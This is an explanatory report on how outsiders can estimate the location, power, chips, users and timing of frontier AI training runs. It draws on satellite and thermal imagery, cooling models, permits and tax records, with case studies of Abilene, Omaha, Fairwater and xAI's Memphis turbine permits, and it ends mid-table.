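# What satellite images, power permits and other public evidence reveal about frontier AI training, and what compute-provider reports add

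## What would a government need to know about a frontier training run?

Companies train frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips. A data center can draw as much electricity as a small city. The computation that produces a model is called a training run. China, the European Union, Britain and the United States have all written or proposed rules that make companies report on this work. To enforce such rules, a government needs a way to learn that a company plans a run or has begun one. The land, power, chips and money that a run needs all leave traces, so outsiders can learn something about the run from them. The firms that own the computers know more, and the developer, the company that trains the model, knows the most.

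Governments cannot simply rely on what developers tell them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that frontier development happens largely inside private firms, and that officials often depend on information these firms report about themselves and have growing incentives to obscure. Computing offers a possible check on these reports because it is physical. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ranks it among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

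### Inside the building

A training run is one job spread over thousands of chips, typically for weeks. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each round based on its errors. Each chip handles a share of the work, and the chips have to pool their corrections before the next round can start, so they need very fast links, and one slow chip can hold up the rest. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn in this stage. No single machine is fast enough for this work. The think tank IFP estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023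 model, on an iPhone 12 would take more than 60,000 years.

Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Each job needs only a small group of chips and doesn't depend on the others, but inference can run on the same hardware as training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, notes in its definition of an AI data center that companies may use one to experiment on, train and deploy models. The first two buildings at OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, share one network designed for both training and inference, according to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025).

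Training and inference also overlap within a single run. Reinforcement learning requires the model to produce huge numbers of attempts, and producing them is inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish accounts of their computing use and count these attempts as internal inference. If a government asked only whether a site was doing training or inference, a truthful answer could mislead it.

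### FLOP, H100-equivalents and IT power

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. California's AI law SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed at 8-bit precision. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts one H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at that precision.

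IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone. Total facility power also includes cooling and losses. By default, Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

Abilene shows how the units fit together. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each of the eight buildings at about 103 megawatts of IT power. An Nvidia GB200 chip needs roughly 2,090 watts once its share of the servers and networking is in the sum, and it does the work of about 2.53 H100s, on the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). So:

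- 103 million watts ÷ 2,090 watts ≈ 49,000 chips
- 49,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 125,000 H100-equivalents
- 125,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second

At that speed, one building would need a little under five days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Real runs fall well short of peak speed. At a third of peak, the run would take two weeks, and the other seven buildings would be free for other work.

The whole Abilene campus comes to 824 megawatts and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. News reports often give Abilene 1.2 gigawatts, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of total facility power, 147 megawatts for each of eight buildings. Using that larger number in the calculation above would overstate the site's computing by about 40%.

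### Four roles

One company may fill all four roles in a training run, or four different companies may fill them. Someone owns the land or puts up the building, and someone owns the chips. A compute provider owns or operates AI computers and rents them to others. The developer trains the model.

Google owns data centers, fills them with chips it designs, and allots part of the capacity to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. About half of Google's capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, so Google both develops AI and provides computing to a rival developer.

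OpenAI rents the computing it uses at Abilene. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, and Crusoe puts up the buildings. Oracle leases the site for 15 years, according to The Decoder, and committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips for it, according to TechSpot. Oracle is therefore both chip owner and compute provider, while Lancium and Crusoe share the role of landowner and builder. This arrangement is normal for the independent developers, since cloud partners own virtually all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

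Knowing who fills one role at a site does not reveal who fills the others. Fortune (2026) reported that Crusoe is building two more "AI factory" buildings and a power plant beside the OpenAI campus, on the same tract of land, this time with Microsoft as the customer. A role can also change hands without any construction. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, owns Colossus 1 in Memphis and had used it for its own work. In 2026 it agreed to rent the entire site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

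### The seven facts

A government that wants early notice of a frontier training run needs seven facts. The middle column of the table below shows what Epoch AI's public profile of Abilene contained in November 2026.

| Fact | Abilene | Use to a government |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Abilene, Texas | Whose law applies, and where to send an inspector or point a satellite |
| Power | 824 MW of IT power | An upper limit on the computing the site can hold |
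| Chips | Nvidia B200 and B300, about 1.02 million H100-equivalents | Turns megawatts into FLOP per second |
| Owner | Oracle owns the chips | Which company to ask for records, and which could cut off access |
| User | OpenAI | Which developer has to answer for the model |
| Job and its size | No entry | Whether this is a training run at all, and whether it is large enough to matter |
| Start and end | No entry for any run | Whether there is still time to ask questions before the model exists |

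A government that monitors data center construction can have a year or more to prepare for new training capacity. At Abilene, land clearing began by the end of May 2024, the first building was working by late September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were working by November 2026. Even the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But construction doesn't show when a training run will begin, because a developer can start one on any day once the chips are in place.

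A government would need to know who is using a large AI site, because the site may have nothing to do with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had access to less than half the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, and other uses. Counting large data centers would therefore produce many false alarms.

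Most proposals rely on the size of the training run, although it is also the fact with the most problems. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats size as a first filter. A run above some number of FLOP triggers notification and closer study, and the precautions for the model are then based on that study, not on the FLOP count. This filter is practical because it spares nearly everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reasons that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

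The problem is that capable models now take less compute to train. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, was less pessimistic, replying that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and that the compute required for dangerous capabilities is what matters.

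That reply seems right, but a lower threshold would make monitoring harder. On the arithmetic above, a single Abilene building running at a third of its peak speed would finish 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half. A developer could also spread the same job over several weeks on a small part of the site. Either way, the sixth and seventh facts become harder to detect from outside, just as they become more important. Total computing is also an imperfect guide to capability because, as Epoch AI has described, different training techniques yield different amounts of capability for the same computing, so two runs of equal size can produce quite unequal models.

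### Who supplies the facts

Outside observation is evidence about a site or a run that researchers or intelligence agencies gather without the operator's cooperation. Open-source tracking is outside observation that uses only public or purchasable sources. For example, Epoch AI's database covers 96 sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's working AI capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

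A provider report is information that a compute provider gives a government about its customers, its computers or the large jobs run on them. A developer disclosure is information that a developer gives a government or the public about its own models or computing.

People often confuse these last two, and the policy literature does not always separate them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists several duties together as requirements for "AI companies". One is to notify the government before a frontier training run, which is the developer's job. Another is to report large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, which only the company running the computers is well placed to do.

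The difference matters because the provider and the developer know different things. A provider has bills and technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues judge that this is probably enough to tell a large training job from inference and to measure how much computing it used, but not to establish what data went into the model. A provider also has this data only for its own machines. OpenAI rents principally from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so none of them could measure the total computing in a run that used all three. OpenAI could, and it knows what the run is for, but it also has the most to lose from an unwelcome answer. Providers have interests at stake too, since Microsoft, for example, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI.

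Much of what the public knows about developers' computing comes from what they disclose, mostly voluntarily. OpenAI has published its total capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI still allows a 10% chance that these figures mean total facility power rather than IT power. In September 2026, Anthropic began sharing a measure of how it divides its computing among different kinds of work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These developer disclosures are not provider reports. Oracle is a provider, but its statement to investors that same month that it had delivered six of the eight Abilene buildings to its customer isn't a provider report either, because Oracle made it in public and trackers use it as they would use a permit or a photograph.

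With a company like Google, the distinction between compute provider and developer nearly disappears, since they are the same firm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of monitoring methods, notes that cloud providers' records do not cover computers that a developer keeps on its own premises. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by counting a firm's internal computing arm as a compute provider, so that the firm cannot escape the rules by calling its use internal. The government would then have a second set of records, but both sets would come from the same company.

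## What can satellite images show about an AI data center?

Satellites can photograph a data center without the company's records or consent, but how much the images reveal about its computing is less clear. In late 2024 Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who also led the work on *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is difficult to determine the number of chips, their type or the level of power consumption from a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that satellites cannot see chips indoors, but argues that images can independently confirm what a company has built and how far construction has come, and that they support rough estimates of a site's capacity.

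Most of the public evidence on this disagreement comes from Epoch AI's database of data centers. Someone who helped annotate images for that database wrote the reply, so it doesn't come from a disinterested party. But Epoch publishes its formulas and some of its mistakes, so readers can judge its estimates of power and chips separately.

### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI first learns of most AI data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases, and its researchers turn to satellite images once they have a town or a county. For example, they learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew only that some of these were in Madison County, so they searched images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified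 in Indiana. A search sometimes turns up another company's site. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft buildings.

Cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building, where it looks like rows of rectangular boxes with fans on top. The backup generators, mostly diesel, are also rectangular, but they have no fans and stand in a line along the side of the building. The substation brings in power from the grid, and in the United States it is usually a gray slab covered with metal frames and cables. An equally large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation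 of American Scientists report.

These are rules of thumb. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building, with only the cables showing, and operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may do the same. A substation beside a data center may also serve a neighboring site. The three features don't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, since a large bitcoin mine needs chillers and transformers too.

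Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, about a tenth of the power of one Abilene building. The Federation's author is much less confident and doubts that analysts could find even the largest sites from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. The two claims are compatible if "detect" means recognizing a data center once analysts have a reason to look there. Epoch's experience fits the more cautious view. Epoch relies heavily on tips and acknowledges that its database is missing many sites under 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of computing.

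### What different images show, and what they cost

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at a resolution of 10 meters. Low-resolution images of a given place become available roughly every three days, although clouds can spoil them. These images can show when a company clears the land and when buildings go up.

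Sentinel-2 images are too coarse for counting cooling fans, because even a large fan 5.5 meters across is about half as wide as one pixel. In a commercial image at 30 centimeters per pixel, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide. The small fans on some chillers become distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters. The Federation of American Scientists report puts the minimum resolution for identifying a site's main features at 50 centimeters.

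Commercial suppliers such as Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer for sharp images, and a recent high-resolution image of a site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth has sharp images for free, but the user can't choose the date. Epoch buys existing images and pays for satellites to take new ones, but its profile of a site typically uses only a few sharp images, such as five for Google's site in Omaha and two for Meta's in Eagle Mountain, Utah. Epoch uses the free images to fill in the months between.

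A series of pictures shows the stages of construction in order: the company clears the site, lays foundations, puts up the steel frame, adds a roof and outer walls, and installs cooling and substations. Tests of the finished building come last. An analyst can compare this sequence with the company's announcements, as the Federation's author did for a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The floor layout, visible in pictures from the foundation stage, may also hint at how many rows of computer racks the building will hold.

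### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling system has to carry that heat out of the building. The size of the cooling system is therefore a guide to the amount of power that the computers can use. Epoch gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical models that predict the capacity of a unit from features visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. It uses different models for different types of cooling. Two formulas then turn cooling into power:

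- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which makes the cooling load somewhat larger than the IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Epoch's peak PUE instead divides the most power the facility can draw by the most its computing equipment can draw. Peak PUE tends to be higher than ordinary PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, below the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch uses.

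Omaha is Epoch's showcase for the first part of this calculation. An aerial image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversions, 3 gallons per minute equals one "cooling tower ton", and one such ton removes 4,396 watts of heat:

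- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit confirms only how much heat the towers could remove. The cooling overhead should lie between 1 and the peak PUE, so Epoch's formula would put the building's IT power at 175 megawatts or more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists less than half that, 79 megawatts, for each of the three finished buildings. Spare towers might account for some of the gap, but an accurate estimate of cooling capacity can still be a poor estimate of the computing equipment inside.

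Epoch AI has been able to check its estimates against the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and both estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it compares the model with a second estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's predictions fall between 77% and 118% of these reference values. That range probably understates the model's error for new sites, because the largest error was bigger at first and Epoch then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data.

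Epoch estimates that its IT power figure for a single site will be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 200 megawatts, the actual value would usually be between about 143 and 280 megawatts. An error of this size matters to an investor, but it would not lead a government to mistake a medium-sized site for one of the largest in the world.

A company filing later provided a check on one of these estimates. Epoch counted 121 chillers in a September 2025 image of Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, and judged that they could support 200 megawatts. xAI's owner, SpaceX, has since stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that the first group of chips there had approximately 210 megawatts of "compute power". In *Colossus 2*, Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the AI servers alone, which implies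 239 megawatts of IT power once the other equipment is included. On that reading, the estimate based on chillers was about 16% too low, well within the factor of 1.4. xAI may also have added chillers between the image and the start of operations, which Epoch places in October.

Substation size gives a rougher estimate of a site's power capacity. At xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, the local utility had published the capacity of one substation as 150 megawatts. A third substation looked about the same size from above, so the Federation of American Scientists report estimates that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility's announcement of an additional 150 megawatts for xAI supports this estimate. Epoch's cooling-based estimates for the same site ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

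Combining several kinds of evidence reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. For Abilene, Epoch has six estimates of total facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some come from direct reports and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. Epoch chose the estimate of 147 megawatts as the basis for the published figures.

The cooling model can be badly wrong when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once applied its model for cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan than cooling towers because they use only air instead of evaporating water. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the original result. Epoch caught the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts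 was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the estimate had been believable, the mistake could not have been detected from the image alone.

The cooling model does not cover some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium chips, so Epoch has to estimate its power from other evidence. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, because denser equipment needs heavier cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues more broadly that the huge chillers of a large site are hard to hide. This is convincing for companies that want the cheapest effective cooling, but less so for an operator willing to pay extra to stay hidden.

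Pilz and Heim were therefore too pessimistic about estimating how much power a site *could* use, at least for large sites with visible cooling equipment. Actual consumption is harder to estimate because an image shows the fans but not their speed. Specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, but images do not show where in that range a particular site falls.

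### From megawatts to chips

For the next step the analyst needs information that no picture of a finished building contains. The calculation for Abilene divided IT power by 2,090 watts per chip, and the formula that Epoch AI uses shows where that number comes from:

- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Server overhead covers the rest of the server, such as memory and ordinary processors. IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, the product of the two overheads is about 1.74, so a chip of roughly 1,200 watts needs 2,090 watts in all. The conversion to H100-equivalents is then the same as for Abilene.

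These estimates all depend on the type of chip. Sometimes a company announces it, and when the company also gives the number of chips, Epoch can work backward from the chips to the IT power, a method it trusts more than the cooling model. In most cases Epoch has no such details, so it infers the type from its data on which chips each company owned at the time, assuming that chips are installed three months after they are sold. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, for example, it would assume a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

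Omaha shows how much this assumption matters. The three buildings there have the same estimated IT power, 79 megawatts each, but Epoch credits the first, which opened in April 2024, with about 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second with 48,000, and the third, which opened around June 2026, with 111,000. The difference comes entirely from the chips Epoch assumes are inside. If Google refitted the oldest building with the same type of chips as the newest and kept the power the same, the building's computing capacity would nearly triple, but its roof and cooling towers would look the same.

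Power is an even less reliable guide to computing capacity across countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a site in Inner Mongolia, lists 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents as of August 2026. Meta's Eagle Mountain site has less power, 133 megawatts, but an estimated 151,000 H100-equivalents, because its Nvidia chips do far more computing per watt than Huawei's. An analyst who assumed Horinger used Nvidia chips would overstate its capacity more than twofold.

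Pilz and Heim's doubts about using satellite images to determine the number and type of chips are therefore justified. Analysts can use an image to estimate an upper limit on the power available to the chips, but they need sales data and company statements for the rest, and any error in those sources carries through to the result.

### Is the site running?

A finished building may be months from operating, because workers still have to install and connect the racks and then test the system. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not in place by then. The actual delay varies. At Omaha, Epoch dated the first building's start to six months after its roof was complete, and the second's to eight months after.

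A data center can look complete in satellite images months before it starts operating. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the first building's cooling and backup generators all looked complete in September 2025, though construction continued around it. The building itself looked complete by late January 2026. It became operational on April 16, which Epoch AI knows only because Microsoft announced it on X. Equipment left around a building can be a better sign of its status than the building's appearance. In May 2026, equipment was still lying around the perimeter of a building at Fairwater's sister site near Atlanta, so Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* treats that building as still in testing then and puts its start in mid-June.

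Fans that are turning are a better sign. A satellite camera typically records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade leaves colored smears in the image while a motionless one does not. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* relies on this effect:

- On September 8, 2025, only a few fans showed the colored smears, and construction equipment stood on unfinished ground. Epoch concluded that Meta was still testing both buildings.
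- Epoch then assumed that testing would take 90 days, which gave an estimated start of December 7.
- In early May 2026 many fans showed the smears and cars stood at the entrances. Epoch called this strong evidence that both buildings were running.

The December date is a guess between two observations almost eight months apart, and a frontier training run could start and finish in that gap. Frequent sharp images would narrow the gap, but each costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. The cars add little evidence because, as the Federation's author points out, vehicles show only that staff are probably on site, and people also drive to a building that they are still testing. Moving fans have also been useful outside the United States. In August 2026, Epoch used them to conclude that one of the buildings at Horinger was operating.

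Heat is more direct evidence of whether a data center is running. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* describes thermal drone flights over a campus in Red Oak, Texas, made up of 52-megawatt units. An industry database listed one unit as under construction, with a start date of February 28, 2026, but the thermal images showed it already running on January 21. Two neighboring units looked complete but were not yet running, which would have been easy to miss in an ordinary photograph. SynMax, which sells this kind of data, charges $1,000 per visit, similar to the price of one sharp satellite image.

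A single flight shows only that a unit is running on that day. From satellite images, SynMax had estimated that the same Red Oak unit probably started in July 2025, six months before the drone flight, and the flight could not confirm or rule out that date. Repeated flights would give a better date. Thermal images also show which equipment is in use. At Abilene, SynMax found every heat exchanger on the second building warm, and took this as a sign that the computing load was spread evenly through the building. The news outlet Floodlight also used a drone for *'A different set of rules'*, and recorded some of the gas turbines at Colossus 1 running in January 2026.

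Drones need somewhere nearby to fly from, which a government that suspected a secret site abroad would seldom have. Thermal satellites could be used instead, but the commercial supply is limited. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. It showed which chillers and transformers were active and which parts of the site were dormant. SatVu described the image as near-real-time, but the company had no working satellite then, so the image presumably came from its archive. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* reports that SatVu's first satellite failed after about six months in orbit and that its replacement, HotSat-2, came into service more than two years later, after a launch in March 2026. At 3.5 meters, HotSat-2 should be able to detect warm buildings and substations.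 The Federation of American Scientists report still lists thermal images of working data centers as a subject for future research.

### How long construction takes

Land clearing is the earliest stage visible in satellite images, so the advance warning they can provide is roughly the time from clearing to operation. The table shows this interval for six sites, using dates from Epoch's profiles.

| Site | Land clearing | First computing in operation | Months |
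|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 |
| OpenAI, Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 |
| Meta, Eagle Mountain | October 2023 | December 2025 | 26 |
| Google, Omaha | November 2021 | April 2024 | 28 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 |

xAI built Colossus 2 so quickly partly because it started with an existing building. Such conversions are worrying for a government because a company that converts a warehouse or factory skips the stages that are easiest to see. The other five sites took between 16 and 33 months. Epoch says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is true of Abilene but not of either Fairwater site.

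Size doesn't seem to slow construction much. SynMax reports that the largest campuses often finish sooner than medium-sized ones because they use prefabricated parts and temporary power, and that the median project now takes five months less than in older forecasting models. Reaching a full gigawatt takes longer than opening the first building. In November 2025 Epoch estimated that it takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of total facility power. The lower figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, which proved optimistic. Epoch later estimated that the site passed 1 gigawatt between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after land clearing.

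Images also support forecasts. Epoch expects Google to add two more buildings at Omaha because it has cleared enough land for them. Epoch assumes the next one will take a year and eight months from foundation to operation, as the last one did. The land was still empty in May 2026. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, an image from the same month showed new grading for a group of nine buildings on ground that Microsoft had prepared for a different design. The expected completion date for the whole site has moved from September 2027 to May 2028.

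When Epoch launched its database in November 2025, it also made several predictions for 2026. It expected the first phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin to open in March, but it opened in April. It expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power in February, which was at least two months too early. It expected Abilene to pass 1 gigawatt in July, but by September Oracle had delivered only six buildings, which total about 880 megawatts at 147 megawatts each. It expected Fairwater Atlanta to come close to 1 gigawatt in March, but by June the site had an estimated 636 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 760 megawatts for the whole facility using Epoch's usual multiplier. All four sites grew more slowly than Epoch predicted, so a government relying on these predictions would have prepared too early.

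## What do air, building and tax records add?

Local records often show who owns a data center and how large the owner plans to make it, which a satellite image doesn't. In the United States, a company needs permits to build a data center and to pollute the air or water, and many local governments post the applications online. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search these records. When its researchers know only which town a site is in, they can often find a more precise address in a permit.

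### What each record contains

Data centers normally need an air permit even if all their power comes from the grid, because their backup diesel generators pollute the air. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Gas turbines used for on-site power also need an air permit. Permit applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner.

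| Record | Facts it can give | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for diesel generators | Location, owner, a rough figure for power | Before the generators go in |
| Air permit for gas turbines | Location, owner, on-site power | Before the turbines go in, unless the regulator exempts them |
| Building permit | Location, owner, number and layout of buildings | Before construction |
| Water permit | Location, owner, sometimes a responsible officer | Before land clearing, for stormwater |
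| Tax-abatement agreement | Location, the company getting the tax break, promised investment | Usually before construction |

Air, building and tax records don't show which chips a site uses, which training job runs there or when. They show who uses the site only when the user also owns the site or its power plant.

Air permits come early because the law requires them before construction starts. Under the federal Clean Air Act, this rule covers plants that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. Mississippi also requires construction permits for smaller sources, and it opens applications for major sources to public comment. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the civil rights organization's lawsuit against xAI, is based on these rules.

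Tax agreements are useful because a company that wants a tax break has to identify itself and its project. Epoch used one for the Goodnight data center of Crusoe, which also constructs the buildings at Abilene. But the promised investment is only a rough guide to power. Epoch estimates that a data center costs $38 billion in capital per gigawatt of IT power, with $12 billion for construction and the rest for servers and networking. A promise of $1.2 billion could mean a 100-megawatt site if it covers only construction, or a 32-megawatt site if it also covers servers and networking.

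### Backup generators as a guide to power

Operators often buy enough backup generators to run the whole site at its peak. Suppose a permit lists 100 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, which together could supply 300 megawatts. Dividing by 1.2, Epoch's usual multiplier for the largest cloud companies, gives 250 megawatts of IT power. If some of the generators are spares, the site's total power is lower, so 300 megawatts is a ceiling on it.

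This reasoning fails when the operator buys less backup than the site needs, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. If the operator in the example had bought backup for only a third of its load, the same 100 generators would belong to a 900-megawatt site, and 300 megawatts would be a minimum instead of a maximum. Operators may be buying less backup because a training run can restart from a saved copy after a blackout, so the developer loses time but not the model. This is a problem for governments because generator permits are most likely to understate the size of the sites they care about most. An analyst therefore has to compare the permit with other evidence, such as the cooling equipment.

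### Six estimates for one building

Epoch's best example of such a comparison is Abilene, where six estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. The evidence for Abilene includes the substations, the gas turbines, the cooling equipment around the buildings, and the power and chip figures in Crusoe's 2024 impact report.

The highest estimate is 1.37 times the lowest. For eight buildings, the estimates range from 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts. If we use Epoch's ratio of facility power to IT power at Abilene and 2,090 watts per chip, one building would hold about 47,000 chips on the lowest estimate and 64,000 on the highest.

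Epoch judged 147 megawatts, near the bottom of the range, to be the most trustworthy and consistent value, rather than taking the midpoint of about 165. It prefers chip counts to cooling estimates. It also treats an air permit as good evidence of how much backup power the company plans, and a new image of cooling equipment as evidence, with wide error bars, of how much power the site can use today. A permit and an image can therefore give different figures that are both correct if the company has built only part of what it planned.

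Six estimates are weaker evidence if several share a source. Crusoe's report, for example, could supply both a direct power figure and the chip count for a second estimate, so a mistake in the report would affect both. The narrow range of estimates at Abilene is reassuring mainly because cooling equipment and substations are physical evidence that doesn't depend on what Crusoe published.

### The Colossus turbines in Memphis

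xAI opened Colossus 1 in June 2024 and used gas turbines as a stopgap until the grid could supply enough power. That August the Shelby County Health Department's position was that the turbines needed no air permit because they were temporary, according to the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). A letter to the department on behalf of four environmental and community groups, *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), disputed this later that month.

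Opponents of xAI's turbines had no permit to consult, so they counted the turbines from a plane. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. Local officials said xAI was running only 15, but thermal images showed nearly all 35 in operation, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), a legal group that opposed the turbines. Willison (2025) quotes a webinar speaker's argument for xAI that temporary sources can stay for up to 364 days a year without a permit.

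On July 2, 2025, the county granted a permit for 15 turbines (Southern Environmental Law Center, *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center*, 2025). Around that time, 24 turbines were still on site (Ars Technica, *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*). A satellite image from October 19 showed 12.

The July 2025 permit made such counts more useful because it set a limit of 15 turbines, which anyone with a recent image could check. Until then, the county had set no written limit for the 35 photographed turbines to exceed. The Federation of American Scientists report states that xAI already had permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the 35 clearly violated them, but the county's position in August 2024 and the date of the permit contradict this.

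### The Colossus turbines in Mississippi

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its main gas plant is about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator. On July 25, 2025, an xAI vice president told the state's environmental department about the company's plans for the turbines. Four days later, the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that they were exempt. It considered them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer and "temporary" because each would leave within 12 months, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

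Both NAACP filings present one side of a lawsuit, but they draw on emails between xAI's consultant and the regulator, which readers can compare with photographs.

| Date | Consultant's emails to the regulator | Aerial and satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | 3 turbines on site, 16 planned | |
| September 10, 2025 | 18 planned, 400.5 MW in total | |
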